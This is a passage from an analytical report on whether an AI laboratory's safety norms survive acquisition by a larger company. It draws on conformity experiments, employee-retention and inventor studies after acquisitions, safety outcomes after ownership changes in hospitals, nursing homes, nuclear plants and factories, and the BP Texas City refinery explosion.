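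The wording of a norm may also matter. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* tested a rule about imaginary creatures, "Glerks are not allowed to eat purple berries", which participants passed along four generations. A bare rule of this kind appeared in 91% of responses in the first generation and still appeared in 63% in the fourth. Participants also continued to regard the act as forbidden. An explicit rule such as "No release without the committee's approval" might therefore last longer than a vaguer understanding that people should be careful. However, participants lost nothing by passing on the rule about berries, so the result may not hold for a rule that delays a launch.

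None of these experiments shows how many years a group's norms would last after an acquisition. The experimenters chose when people left, whereas departures in a real acquisition depend on pay, loyalty and the job market, so estimating how fast norms erode requires employment records.

### One ally against a majority

A parent company can keep every member of a safety team and still weaken dissent by spreading them across the organization. Solomon Asch's experiments from the 1950s are relevant here. He asked people to say which of three lines matched a fourth, but most of the people in the room were confederates who gave the same wrong answer aloud before the real participant spoke.

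*The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports that Asch's 123 participants gave wrong answers in 36.8% of the trials in which the confederates did. An analysis of 44 close replications found an average of 25%, and Franzen and Mader's replication with 210 people in Bern found 33%. Most participants still answered correctly in most trials.

Asch also ran versions in which one confederate gave the correct answer. Participants with this ally followed the majority far less often. Errors rose sharply if the ally joined the majority partway through, but rose less if the ally left the room.

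Ten safety researchers who work together have allies in every meeting. If the parent assigns each of them to a different product team, all ten keep their jobs, but each may be the only person in the room who wants to wait. The difference between an ally who leaves and one who switches sides also suggests that a respected founder who stays and endorses the parent's schedule may discourage dissent more than one who resigns over it. But scattered researchers can still message one another, which Asch's participants could not do.

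Release decisions often lack the right answers that the line task has, so political questions are a closer comparison. Franzen and Mader also tested these, asking for example whether trade unions should have more power, and found a conformity rate of 38%. They describe an older experiment in which Crutchfield asked whether society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened. Agreement was 19% among people answering alone and 58% among those who believed that others had agreed. Crutchfield's participants answered anonymously, so fear of looking foolish in public can't fully explain the difference.

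Paying people for correct answers can reduce or increase conformity. When Franzen and Mader paid for correct answers about the lines, errors fell from 33% to 25%. In an experiment by Baron and colleagues, 90 participants had to identify people they had seen. A reward cut conformity by about half when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. Other studies of payment conflict, and several are very small. Judging whether a new AI model is dangerous is hard, so if the pattern for hard tasks holds, high stakes might make an uncertain safety reviewer defer to the group.

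### Rank, careers and conviction

Participants in all these experiments could disagree without risking much. The manager in Weber and Camerer's experiment couldn't fire anyone, the majority in Asch's had no say over promotions, and the sessions ended within hours. At a company, the person proposing a launch may also write the annual assessment of the person reviewing it. People would probably conform more if their careers were at stake, so the experiments may understate how quickly a parent company's norms displace a team's.

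Moral conviction should help inherited norms last. MacNeil and Sherif conceded that nobody in their study cared much about a moving light, and noted that attitudes on subjects like politics and religion can last for generations, even when they no longer suit the conditions. Many AI safety researchers hold their views about catastrophic risk more like political beliefs than like opinions about a light.

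Group norms affect even moral choices, however. *People conform to social norms when gambling with lives or money* assigned students to groups with either cautious or risk-seeking norms and found that the students conformed, even when the imagined stakes were human lives. *The cultural transmission of cooperative norms* cites earlier evidence that people adopt selfish norms more readily than cooperative ones. If haste likewise spreads more easily than caution, a careful team that joins a hurried company will change more than the company does.

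A team also loses a researcher's conviction about safety when that researcher leaves. If the most committed researchers resign first, as Hirschman's argument about exit suggests, the colleagues who stay have fewer allies.

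## Employment and patent records after acquisitions

Wage records, résumés and patents show who left and who stayed after an acquisition, and so how many of the people who knew a team's old habits were still there to teach them. They don't measure how careful anyone was.

### Kim's census study

In *Organizational Mismatch*, Kim (2020) used US Census Bureau data to follow the staff of 3,700 high-tech start-ups (firms less than ten years old) that other companies bought between 1990 and 2011. About 300,000 non-founder employees moved to the buyers.

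People often leave new jobs quickly, even without an acquisition, so Kim compared the acquired workers with regular hires who joined the same buyer in the same year. By the following year, 34% of the acquired workers had left, against 12% of the regular hires. Somers, in *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why*, gives the first figure as 33%, which is also roughly the rate in Kim's data after matching on earnings, age and gender. The table uses the matched workers, and its last column is the sum of the two before it.

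| Years after the deal | Regular hires gone | Extra departures among acquired workers | Acquired workers gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10.8% | 21.7 points | about 33% |
| Two | 35.0% | 13.6 points | about 49% |
| Three | 51.7% | 9.0 points | about 61% |

Acquired workers are about three times as likely to leave as the comparison group in the first year, but only 1.2 times as likely by the third. Kim told Knowledge at Wharton that they are twice as likely to leave, without separating the years. Almost all of the extra departures happen early, and after the first year roughly a quarter of the remaining workers in both groups leave each year.

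The 61% is the relevant figure for whether a norm survives, because a researcher who has left can't train a newcomer, whatever the reason for leaving. The nine extra points are closer to the effect of the purchase, but they probably understate it. Kim compares acquired staff with people hired individually, which is useful to a buyer choosing between the two. Estimating what would have happened to the team without a sale would require a comparison with settled staff at start-ups that nobody bought, and settled staff usually leave more slowly than new hires.

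The losses are also somewhat larger than the table shows. Kim counted only people who worked for the buyer for at least two quarters, which left out the roughly 10% who never really joined. Including them would lower the share still there after three years from about 39% to about 35%.

Most of these companies did not resemble an AI laboratory. The typical start-up had about 42 employees, the typical acquired worker earned about $56,000 a year, and only 7% of the start-ups were in scientific research and development. Leading AI researchers have far better outside offers than these workers did, so they can leave more easily, but buyers also have more reason to pay them to stay.

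### Working for a company one did not choose

Kim's explanation is that acquired workers, unlike regular hires, did not choose their new employer. Founders and early investors usually negotiate a sale without telling the rest of the staff. Eric Jackson, a former PayPal executive, recalled that most of PayPal's employees learned of its sale only when the companies announced it. Someone who applies to a large company is presumably willing to put up with its bureaucracy, whereas an engineer at a start-up may have taken that job to avoid bureaucracy.

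To test this, Kim needed a measure of how badly two firms fitted together that did not depend on what happened after the deal. Kim calculated what share of the employees who left each firm before the acquisition went to other start-ups. If the share was 40% for the start-up and 15% for the buyer (invented figures), the start-up had probably attracted people who liked small, young companies, and Kim classed the pair as mismatched. Kim compared each regular hire's previous employer with the buyer in the same way.

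Mismatch raised departures among acquired workers by about eight percentage points in each of the three years, but made practically no difference among regular hires. Where there was no mismatch, the extra departures among acquired workers had shrunk to 4.4 points by the third year, a gap that could be due to chance. This is good evidence for Kim's explanation, because regular hires, who had chosen the buyer, seem to have already taken the mismatch into account.

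The measure can also forecast departures, since it uses only information from before the sale. In an earlier draft, *Predictable Exodus* (2019), Kim sorted the start-ups into four groups by the share of former employees who had gone to other start-ups. Acquired workers from the highest group were about 12 percentage points more likely to leave within three years than those from the lowest.

The draft describes Dialpad, an internet-calling company that Yahoo bought in 2005. Almost all of its 40 employees joined Yahoo, but more than 70% of them left within three years despite financial incentives to stay. They disliked an environment that put procedures and coordination ahead of speed.

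Departures after an acquisition may not make a team less cautious. Dialpad's staff left because Yahoo was too slow for them, and a former start-up employee told Kim that at big firms "the priority is minimizing mistakes". If the impatient people leave first, the team that remains may be more careful than the original one. But at an AI lab whose researchers think the parent is too hasty, the cautious people would leave first. Kim's measure can't distinguish these cases because it records only a preference for start-ups.

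Kim could not distinguish resignations from dismissals either. Acquired workers who left were not noticeably more likely to become unemployed than regular hires who left. This suggests that buyers had not simply fired the acquired workers, although a dismissed engineer may find another job within weeks. If buyers had wanted only the technology, start-ups with patents should have lost more staff, but Kim found that they did not.

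Kim's theory predicts fewer early departures after a licence-and-hire deal than after an acquisition, because the researchers sign new contracts with the parent and so have more choice. But the alternative may be to stay at a start-up that has just lost its founders and most of its engineers, and a researcher who accepts the parent's offer for that reason hasn't chosen it in the way a regular applicant has.

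### Senior staff, founders and experienced buyers

In Kim's regressions, well-paid workers were less likely to leave than their lower-paid colleagues, but the difference was less than half as large among acquired workers as among regular hires. Regular hires in the top quarter of the buyer's pay range were 4.6 percentage points less likely than other regular hires to have left by the second year. Among acquired workers, the difference was 2 points. These results support a narrower claim than Kim's statement that high earners among the acquired workers were especially likely to leave. High pay was not more weakly linked to staying among acquired workers in the first year, perhaps because people were waiting for shares to vest.

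Ng and Stuart (2022), in *Acquired employees versus hired employees*, provide stronger evidence about senior and technical staff. They combined data on two decades of acquisitions of venture-backed companies with more than 30 million résumés, and matched each acquired employee with a similar person the same buyer had hired directly that year. The acquired employees left at a much higher rate. The difference was larger for people with senior jobs or advanced degrees, and departures were highest in executive, technical, business development and sales roles. AI safety researchers often have doctorates, and the people who can stop a launch are usually senior, so these results are more relevant to AI than Kim's averages.

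In Analysis Group's interview *Does Acquihiring Lead to Better Outcomes in the Technology Sector?*, Stuart gave two reasons for the departures. One was poor fit, as in Kim's theory. The other was that employees who held shares in the start-up may have made enough from the sale to leave. Kim doubted that money explained much of the census result, since founders receive most of the gains and the main sample excluded them. Ordinary researchers at an AI lab with valuable shares may also become rich, in which case both reasons apply.

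The published version of Kim's study gives more reason than the drafts to think that acquired teams can be kept together. Kim (2024), in *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, still found that acquired workers left at significantly higher rates than regular hires, but also argued that people who have worked together are worth more together, which gives them a reason to stay. The difference from regular hires was smaller among workers with longer service at the start-up, where the founders remained, and where the buyer kept the start-up structurally separate. A parent that wants to keep an AI lab's habits could try to retain the founders and keep the lab separate. But these conditions may not have caused people to stay, since founders probably leave sooner when a deal is going badly, and buyers may be more willing to leave a well-run company alone.

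Practice also seems to help buyers keep staff. Among companies that bought several start-ups, each earlier purchase reduced departures from a mismatched start-up by about 0.9 percentage points, according to the 2020 draft. At that rate, the extra departures due to mismatch would disappear after roughly four to six deals. The buyers did not get better at avoiding mismatched start-ups, so they had apparently learned how to keep the staff of the ones they bought. Google had bought dozens of start-ups, and an AI team that joins such a company may lose fewer people than Kim's averages suggest. However, a buyer can retain employees with money and interesting projects while changing everything about how they review a release.

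### Why other counts are lower or higher

*These Employees Should Brush Off Their Resumes After an Acquisition*, by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, reports that about 18% of employees at acquired companies had left the parent 18 months after the deal. That is far fewer than in Kim's matched figures, which are 33% after one year and 49% after two.

Much of the difference comes from the samples. Revelio included only deals in which both companies had at least 2,000 employees, while Kim's typical start-up had 42. Someone who already works for a company of several thousand people has less to adjust to when a bigger one buys it. Revelio also looked at a more recent decade and at companies of any age. Kim excluded people who left within two quarters, but this can't explain the difference because it lowers Kim's figure. Kim's sample is the better guide for an AI start-up of fifty or two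 hundred people. A merger between two large laboratories under one parent may be more like the deals Revelio studied.

Revelio's data on senior managers are consistent with Ng and Stuart's. Nearly 20% of senior managers at the acquired companies had left after 18 months, the highest rate at any level of seniority. Revelio suggests that they may leave because they have lost decision-making power, or because the parent company prefers its own executives. Either would weaken a review process that depended on one senior person's willingness to say no.

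Retention also depends on the buyer's reason for the deal. *Predictable Exodus* cites Aaron Chatterji and Arun Patro's study of roughly 100 acqui-hires between 2009 and 2013. The buyers shut down the start-up's product in the vast majority of cases, but about 90% of the engineers stayed for at least a year. The draft also cites a study of pharmaceutical companies by Cunningham and colleagues, which found that buyers retained only 22% of the inventors. Parent companies that buy AI teams for their people will probably keep most of the model builders for the first year. There is less reason to expect this of safety staff, whom the parent may regard as duplicates of people it already employs.

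None of these counts covers AI research teams separately, and all of Kim's deals predate the current competition for AI researchers. The counts give a plausible but wide range for an AI team's losses.

### How quickly the original staff become a minority

The following illustration turns departure rates into the make-up of a team. A parent buys a laboratory with 100 employees. A third leave in the first year, as in Kim's study, and a fifth of those remaining leave in each later year:

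100 → 67 → 54 → 43

About 43 of the original staff remain after three years. At Kim's own later departure rate of roughly a quarter a year, 38 or 39 would remain.

If the parent company hires enough people in the first year to double the laboratory's size to 200, 67 of the members, or one in three, would have worked there before the sale. Each of those 67 would have two newcomers to teach. If the team then stays at 200, the original staff would make up about a fifth of it after three years.

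Growth accounts for much of this, so fast-growing laboratories face a large part of the problem even without a change of owner. An independent rival that also doubled to 200 people but lost 12 of its first 100 would have 88 of them left, or 44% of its staff. In this example, being bought lowers the original members' share by about ten percentage points, while doubling would have halved it even if nobody had left.

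Each departure matters more in a small group. If the laboratory had ten safety researchers who left at the same rate as everyone else, four would remain after three years, and one more resignation would remove a quarter of the remaining group's experience. If the most committed left first, as Hirschman would expect, those who stayed would also poorly represent the original team's views.

A minority can still pass on its norms. In MacNeil and Sherif's experiment, newcomers kept following the milder norm after everyone who had learned it directly had left. But new hires at an AI company can also learn from the parent company's other employees, who may outnumber the original team by a thousand to one.

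### What integration does to inventors

People who stay after an acquisition may work differently. Patents give some indication of this because they name their inventors, so researchers can track the same person before and after the acquisition and compare that person with inventors elsewhere.

*Acquisition Integration and Productivity Losses in the Technical Core* (Paruchuri, Nerkar and Hambrick, 2006) followed 3,933 inventors at acquired pharmaceutical companies. Integration generally reduced the number of patent applications they filed, and the drop was largest among those who lost the most social status and centrality in the combined company.

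Safety staff are in particular danger of losing their standing. The head of safety at a small lab may talk to its founder every day, and everyone may know that a warning from her can delay a launch. After integration, she may be one of forty people at her grade and report to a manager who has never worked with her, but an employment record would still count her as retained.

Kapoor and Lim (2007) reported a related pattern among semiconductor inventors in *The impact of acquisitions on the productivity of inventors at semiconductor firms*. Acquired inventors produced less than inventors at companies that had not been acquired, and their productivity converged with that of the buyer's own inventors. They did better when the two firms' routines overlapped more and when the acquired firm was large relative to the buyer. Kapoor and Lim attributed the convergence partly to incentives and partly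 to knowledge. If safety work follows the same pattern, a small lab's testing habits will become more like the parent's, whether those are better or worse. Labs whose review process already resembles the parent's would also suffer least.

More recent work on drug and biotechnology companies confirms the losses. *The Impact of Acquisitions in the Biotechnology Sector on R&D Productivity* (2022) notes that most earlier studies found that productivity fell after mergers and acquisitions. It also points out that some inventors move to roles that don't produce patents, so a drop in someone's patents doesn't necessarily mean they have become less able. ProMarket's *Do Pharmaceutical Acquisitions Undermine Innovation by Disrupting Human Capital* (2026) reports that inventor retention and productivity both fell after acquisitions. Inventors who stayed produced 57% of their later patents jointly with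 colleagues from the buyer, but their output still fell, so a lack of contact between the two sides is unlikely to fully explain the decline.

Li and Wang (2022) tracked inventors' careers from 1976 to 2019 and found that mixed teams from the buyer and the acquired company produced more path-breaking patents than teams from either side alone. Companies may have put their best inventors on the mixed teams, which would make collaboration look more productive than it is. Even so, the finding weakens the case for a general rule that a parent should leave an acquired lab alone, and joint work between a lab's safety staff and the parent's engineers could improve the work of both groups.

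The timing of integration seems to matter too. Zollo and colleagues, who counted new products rather than patents, found that the early harm from integration disappeared as the acquired firms developed more products. Integration also reduced launches by firms that had never launched a product before the sale. A research summary from Smeal, Penn State's business school, advises buyers against integrating gradually and against ending a team's autonomy during its most exploratory work. A safety group that is still inventing tests for a new kind of model is doing such exploratory work, and would have more to lose from a reorganisation than one applying an established procedure.

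A buyer must also decide whether to keep the team whole. *Acqui-hires* reports that buyers tended to place teams with disruptive know-how intact in an existing business unit and give their founders high-status positions. They dispersed teams with less disruptive know-how. Founders left early more often when the arrangement did not suit the team's know-how. The buyer of an AI lab might well consider its model builders disruptive and its safety reviewers ordinary, and so keep the builders together while spreading the reviewers across its product teams. Asch's experiments suggest that the reviewers would then find it harder to object.

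All these studies measure output, which is an imperfect proxy for care. A laboratory that adds a month of testing before each release will launch fewer products, so a count of launches can't distinguish it from a laboratory that has lost its best people. The patent studies are good evidence that integration disrupts how researchers work, but they can't show whether it disrupts safety checks too.

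### Where the people who leave go

A norm that disappears from the acquired team may survive in companies its former members start. Kim (2020) found in *Startup Acquisitions, Relocation, and Employee Entrepreneurship* that acquisitions substantially increased the rate at which employees founded new companies, both inside and outside the start-up's industry. The founders came disproportionately from the most skilled staff. Kim suggests that a new owner may not prioritize acquired employees' ideas, so the employees leave to pursue them.

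The increase was larger when the buyer moved the start-up to its own location, and mostly absent when the start-up stayed where it was. Keeping a laboratory in its home city may therefore help the buyer retain the people most likely to start a rival.

A cautious researcher who leaves to run a careful company elsewhere does little for the parent's customers, but the public could benefit considerably, because a safety norm lost at one laboratory may spread to several others. The move could also do harm if the new company competes with the old one and both shorten their tests to launch first. Kim counted the new companies, but nobody in these studies examined whether the founders had brought their old safety habits with them.

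## Measured safety after ownership changes in hospitals, nursing homes, nuclear plants and factories

Employment and patent records can show who left an acquired company and how much the remaining staff produced, but not whether anyone was hurt. Hospitals, nursing homes, nuclear plants and factories count injuries, infections, deaths or near-accidents, and thousands of these sites have changed owners. Harm became more common after some of these changes and rarer after others.

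### Comparing sites that changed hands with sites that did not

Kannan, Bruch and Song (2023), in *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes Associated With Private Equity*, studied US hospitals that private-equity firms had bought. Such a firm typically loads the debt for the purchase onto the acquired company and sells it again within three to seven years. At these hospitals, infections after certain operations rose from 10.8 to 21.6 per 10,000 stays that involved such an operation. At similar hospitals that no private-equity firm had bought, the rate fell from 17.5 to 12.6. As in the earlier example of two laboratories' review times, the change to put down to the purchase is the difference between the two changes:

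(21.6 − 10.8) − (12.6 − 17.5) = 15.7 extra infections per 10,000 stays

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The main studies of these industries all use some form of it, usually adjusting for factors such as patients' age. The adjusted estimate for surgical infections is 16.0, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of −2.3 to 34.2. Because that range includes zero, even this apparently large increase could be due to chance.

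Researchers can't directly test whether acquired hospitals and the others would have changed alike without the sale, but they can check whether the two groups were changing in parallel before it. If the acquired hospitals were already improving faster, researchers can't attribute their faster improvement after the sale to the new owner.

Buyers choose which sites to acquire, so the acquired sites may not be typical even when trends are parallel. Private-equity firms, for example, tended to pick nursing homes with low quality ratings. The results therefore may not apply to the kinds of sites that buyers didn't want.

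### Hospitals and nursing homes

Most hospital buyers are other hospitals. *Changes in Quality of Care after Hospital Mergers and Acquisitions* (Beaulieu, Dafny and colleagues, 2020) compared 246 US hospitals that another hospital or hospital system acquired between 2009 and 2013 with 1,986 that kept their owners. By the third year after the sale, patients' ratings of their experience at the acquired hospitals had fallen by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the other hospitals (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.26), which is comparable to a drop from the 50th percentile to the 41st.

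Deaths within 30 days of admission hardly changed, with an estimated fall of 0.03 percentage points and an interval from a fall of 0.20 to a rise of 0.14. About 6.5% of patients at the comparison hospitals died within 30 days, so the purchases are unlikely to have raised the death rate by more than about one-fiftieth. Readmissions did not change noticeably either.

The acquired hospitals did improve on measures of whether staff had given particular treatments, but almost all of the improvement came before the purchase. Beaulieu and colleagues also warned that new managers can change how staff document treatments, which raises these scores without helping patients. An AI company's count of completed safety tests can also rise through changes in record-keeping, without any gain in safety.

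Patients' ratings of acquired hospitals fell largely where the buyer's own ratings had been low. Beaulieu and colleagues suggest that poor management or staffing practices may have spread from the buyer, but they found no corresponding improvement when the buyer was a good hospital. This subgroup analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. The decline continued over four years, which makes it hard to attribute to temporary disruption from the merger.

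The hospitals in Kannan and colleagues' study fared worse. The study compared 662,095 stays at 51 hospitals that private-equity firms had bought with about 4.2 million stays at 259 matched hospitals. All the patients had Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. The main outcome, the number of conditions that patients acquired in hospital, such as injuries from falls and certain infections, rose by 4.6 per 10,000 stays (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.2), or 25.4%. Bloodstream infections from central lines, which are tubes into large veins, rose by 37.7% even though the hospitals inserted 16.2% fewer lines.

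Deaths in hospital fell slightly at the same hospitals, but their patients had become a little younger and the hospitals were transferring more of them elsewhere. The difference in deaths had disappeared by 30 days after discharge.

The worst result comes from nursing homes, where a similar change in patients nearly hid it. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) examined about 12,400 for-profit homes in the United States, including 1,674 that private-equity firms bought. The patient data covered 4.2 million short Medicare stays, and about one patient in six died during the stay or in the following 90 days. In a simple comparison, the buyouts raised that death rate by 0.3 percentage points, a relative increase of about 2%. But the homes had also begun to admit healthier patients, who should have died less often.

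Gupta and colleagues got around this by using how far patients lived from private-equity-owned homes. Patients usually choose a home nearby, so someone whose nearest home is owned by a private-equity firm is more likely to end up in one, regardless of their health. People who lived relatively close to such homes were almost identical in age and illness to those who lived farther away. When Gupta and colleagues used only the differences in ownership that distance could explain, deaths rose by about 2 percentage points, or 11% of the usual rate. The increase stayed between 9% and 12% whether they counted deaths over 15 days or over a year. They estimated about 22,500 extra deaths in twelve years.

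The 11% strictly applies to patients who go to a home because it is near, who may be less able to compare homes. A further analysis gave a similar average for all Medicare patients in the sample, although a few groups seemed to benefit. The result also held for chains that already owned more than a hundred homes each and stayed about the same size after the buyout. The result therefore concerns who the owner was and what that owner wanted, and can't show what happens when a small organisation becomes part of a big one.

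### Nuclear plants, factories and mines

When US states deregulated their electricity markets around 2000, about half of the country's nuclear reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold power at market prices. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved after the change, although some people had feared that the new owners would cut corners.

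An earlier version of the study, in Hausman's thesis *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013), reports that the transferred reactors had 17% fewer unplanned power changes, which are a sign of a malfunction, than reactors that stayed with the utilities. They also had 46% fewer fires and 35% fewer serious enforcement actions by the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Such events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise, but Hausman could rule out even moderate increases. The transferred plants were also producing more electricity than before, which gave them more opportunities for something to go wrong.

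Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of unplanned shutdowns after correcting what they saw as errors in the data and method. The improvement became much smaller, and without 2008 and 2009 it was no longer distinguishable from zero. Hausman replied in a *Comment* (2019). The two sides disagree about whether safety improved, but neither reported that it got worse, which is surprising given what people had feared.

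Some of these reactors went to an unregulated subsidiary of the same utility, so the study covers a change in how owners earn money as much as a change of owner. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) found that the same reform's effect on how reliably reactors ran varied widely between countries, with the clearest successes in the United States and Canada.

Private-equity firms did badly in nursing homes but have a much better record in factories, warehouses and shops. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, linked 244 buyouts of publicly traded companies to official injury records from individual workplaces. They compared the four years before and after each buyout, and matched each workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same industry. Starting in the second year after the buyout, injuries per employee fell by between 11.1% and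 15.0%, a drop of 0.74 to 1.00 percentage points. The fall was statistically significant in every version of the main analysis.

A new owner could produce the same numbers by discouraging workers from reporting injuries, so Cohn and colleagues also looked at surprise inspections by OSHA, the US workplace safety agency. The chance that an inspector found a serious violation fell by 22% to 29%, which suggests that the workplaces had become safer.

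The improvement did not appear after buyouts of companies that were already private, so leaving the stock market may explain it. Injuries fell most at companies that many analysts followed and whose big shareholders traded often, and Cohn and colleagues tentatively suggest that these companies had been under pressure to show quick profits. This explanation fits *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2022), which found that safety at privately owned US coal mines got worse after listed companies took them over, mainly at the mines where productivity rose most. This trade-off between productivity and safety was also concentrated where the previous owner had stronger local ties.

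There were reasons to expect the opposite. Listed companies have to disclose more and have more reputation to lose, so an accident could cost them more (*Is Public Equity Deadly?*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021). A start-up that joins Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta moves from private to listed ownership, as the mines did, but the parallel is loose because one laboratory hardly affects the share price of such a large company.

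### Explaining the opposite results

How much an accident costs the owner may explain the results better than the type of buyer does. The type of buyer can't be the whole explanation, because private-equity firms had some of the best results and some of the worst.

| Study | Harm after the change of owner | What harm cost the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues, nursing homes | Deaths up 11% | Little, because daily rates from public insurance ignored quality |
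| Kannan and colleagues, hospitals | Hospital-acquired conditions up 25% | Some Medicare payments |
| Hausman, nuclear plants | Fewer unsafe events, or no clear change | Large profits for every day the plant was shut |
| Cohn and colleagues, workplaces | Injuries down 11% to 15% | Lost working time, lawsuits and fines |

Nursing homes in the United States get about three-quarters of their revenue from the government, and patients respond little or not at all to published quality ratings. A home could therefore provide worse care without losing much income. Gupta and colleagues found that quality fell mainly at homes that depended more than average on Medicare. A nuclear plant, by contrast, is cheap to run once built, so its owner loses a great deal of money whenever it stops. Unlike a regulated utility, the new owners could not pass much of that loss on to customers.

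The hospitals fit this pattern less well. Medicare pays less to hospitals that do badly on these conditions, yet the conditions became more common. The penalty may have been too small. A hospital with 10,000 such stays a year would have had 4.6 extra cases. If each had cost the owner $50,000 (an invented figure), the total would have been $230,000, and an owner who saved $1 million on nurses would still have saved money overall.

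Staff cuts probably explain part of the harm. In the nursing homes, the hours per patient worked by front-line assistants, who help people move about and keep them clean, fell by 3%. Deaths rose by about 14% among the patients with the fewest illnesses, who depend more on this kind of care than on skilled nursing, compared with 8% among sicker patients. Kannan and colleagues also suspected staffing, because earlier research had found cuts after such purchases, but they did not measure it. Factories lost jobs after buyouts too, but mostly at sites with few injuries, which suggests that the owners were cutting office staff. The effect on safety therefore depends on which jobs are cut. A parent company that treats an AI lab's safety reviewers as office overhead could cut the people who prevent accidents in order to save money.

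Debt made results worse in both nursing homes and factories. The nursing homes' interest payments more than tripled, and quality fell most at homes with larger liabilities. In the factories, injuries fell less where the buyer had borrowed more, although the data on debt were incomplete. Debt should matter less in AI, at least where a rich technology company pays for the acquisition with its own cash.

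The effect of outside inspection is harder to separate from the effect of an accident's cost, because inspectors are often the reason an accident is expensive. The NRC can order an unsafe plant to shut, and some of its inspectors work permanently on site. Hausman thinks the good result relies heavily on a regulator with that power, and might not hold if rules were weaker or a plant were likely to close soon anyway. The industry also inspects itself through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which operators founded after the Three Mile Island accident because they realised that an accident at one plant could close all of them. Nursing homes had public star ratings, but these gave little protection when patients didn't act on them. Publishing safety information seems to be much less effective than the power to stop an owner from earning money.

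This explanation is based on a comparison of a few very different industries, and no study has tested it across all of them. But it is consistent with the theory that owners neglect anything that doesn't cost or earn them money.

### What carries over to an AI laboratory

Hausman's explanation depends on an overlap between reliability and safety. Much of the maintenance that keeps a reactor running also prevents accidents, so owners who wanted more electricity also got more safety. They have no such commercial reason to fund safety work that doesn't improve reliability. At an AI company, engineers who stop a coding agent from deleting customers' files are also improving the product, and a commercial parent will probably pay for more of that work. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon doesn't improve the product for ordinary customers, so this is the kind of safety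 work to watch after a takeover.

The hospital results suggest that the buyer's own record is also worth examining, and that a careless lab may gain little from a careful parent company. If a lab looks the same a year after the deal, that is only weak evidence that its safety culture has survived, because injuries in the factories did not change until the second year and patients' ratings of the acquired hospitals were still falling in the fourth.

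The comparison with AI companies breaks down over measurement. Medicare defined a list of hospital-acquired conditions and gave them diagnosis codes, so a patient's fall was counted the same way in different hospitals. AI companies have no such agreed list of harms, and a new model can be dangerous in ways that the previous one was not. Even a good reporting system can mislead. Bizet (2017) found that local monitoring of French nuclear stations made managers follow reporting rules more closely but did not change how much care they took over safety. If a lab reports more incidents after a takeover, this may mean only that its staff are reporting them more honestly.

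The nursing homes also show that safety figures can mislead when the mix of people served changes after a sale. A parent company might put a lab's model into office software, where few people try to misuse it, and incidents per user would fall even if the lab had halved its testing. Detecting a decline in safety would require comparing similar users before and after the sale, as Gupta and colleagues did with patients.

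Comparison groups are also scarce for AI labs. Beaulieu and colleagues had almost two thousand comparison hospitals, enough to exclude any within five miles of an acquired hospital in case the purchase had affected it. Leading AI labs are few and all compete with one another, so the purchase of one could affect all the others. They also face much weaker inspection than reactors do. New York will require published safety frameworks, but this is much weaker oversight than an on-site inspector who can get a plant closed.

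The most serious harms may be too rare to count. Kannan and colleagues needed nearly five million hospital stays to measure a change of 4.6 in 10,000. Suppose one AI release in fifty causes a serious accident, and a takeover doubles the risk to one in twenty-five. The lab would still have a 29% chance of no accident over its next thirty releases, compared with 55% if the risk had stayed the same, so a clean record would be only weak evidence that the risk had not doubled.

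Nobody can observe the risk of a meltdown directly, so Hausman had to assume that reactors with fewer fires and shutdowns were also less likely to have a catastrophe. The assumption is reasonable but can fail, as it did at BP's Texas City refinery, where injury rates looked good before the 2005 explosion. Nuclear plant owners also have too little financial reason to prevent a catastrophe, even if they work hard to avoid a week's shutdown, because US law caps what they must pay after an accident and leaves the government to cover the rest.

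## Case histories outside AI: BP, Boeing and Ben & Jerry's

The Texas City refinery changed owners six years before it exploded. It is unusually well documented for an acquired site because investigators later published its budgets, internal emails and staff surveys. A single case like this can show whether values, routines or the authority to stop work failed first, which is hard to tell from statistics on whether harm rose or fell after thousands of hospitals or factories were sold.

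### BP and Amoco

BP, the British oil company, merged with its American rival Amoco at the end of 1998 and took over Amoco's refinery at Texas City. On 23 March 2005, workers there restarted a processing unit after maintenance. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's final report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), they pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without draining any, and faulty instruments failed to warn them that it was filling up. The liquid overflowed and spurted from a tall vent stack. The vapour ignited, killing 15 contractors in and around nearby office trailers and injuring 180 people.

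The stack had no flare to burn off escaping gas, a problem that dated back to Amoco's ownership. Amoco's own safety standard banned new stacks of this kind and required refineries to replace old ones when they made major modifications. In 1993, Amoco considered removing all such stacks as part of a $400 million project but decided that the project cost too much. The Texas City refinery installed a new drum and stack in 1997 and kept the old design. In 2002, under BP, engineers designing a new flare line asked whether to make it big enough for this unit as well. A smaller line saved $150,000, and the refinery manager told staff to "bank the savings". The refinery was therefore already violating Amoco's standard before the merger, and it continued to do so after BP adopted that standard.

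The budget cuts also had two authors. According to an analysis that BP made in 2002, the refinery's fixed costs fell by 52% between 1992 and 1999. BP's chief executive had set a target in 1999 of cutting cash costs by at least 25%, and Texas City's fixed costs fell by 23% that year. Together, these figures give a rough division between the two owners. If costs were 100 in 1992, they were 48 in 1999, and so in 1998 they were:

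48 ÷ (1 − 0.232) = 62.5

Amoco had cut costs by 37.5 percentage points in six years, and BP cut another 14.5 in one. BP's cuts were more than twice as fast, at a plant with less left to cut. This comparison assumes that both percentages count costs in the same way. The head of another BP refinery thought the 25% target was unsafe after so many years of cuts and refused to meet it in full.

BP disputed that budget cuts had hurt safety, and its own accident investigation did not name funding as a root cause, according to EHS Today's *CSB*. A second inquiry, chaired by former US Secretary of State James Baker, did not find enough information to conclude that BP had ever deliberately withheld money for safety (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). The Baker Panel, as it is usually called, did think BP had been too slow to make up for years of low spending.

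### Who lost the power to object

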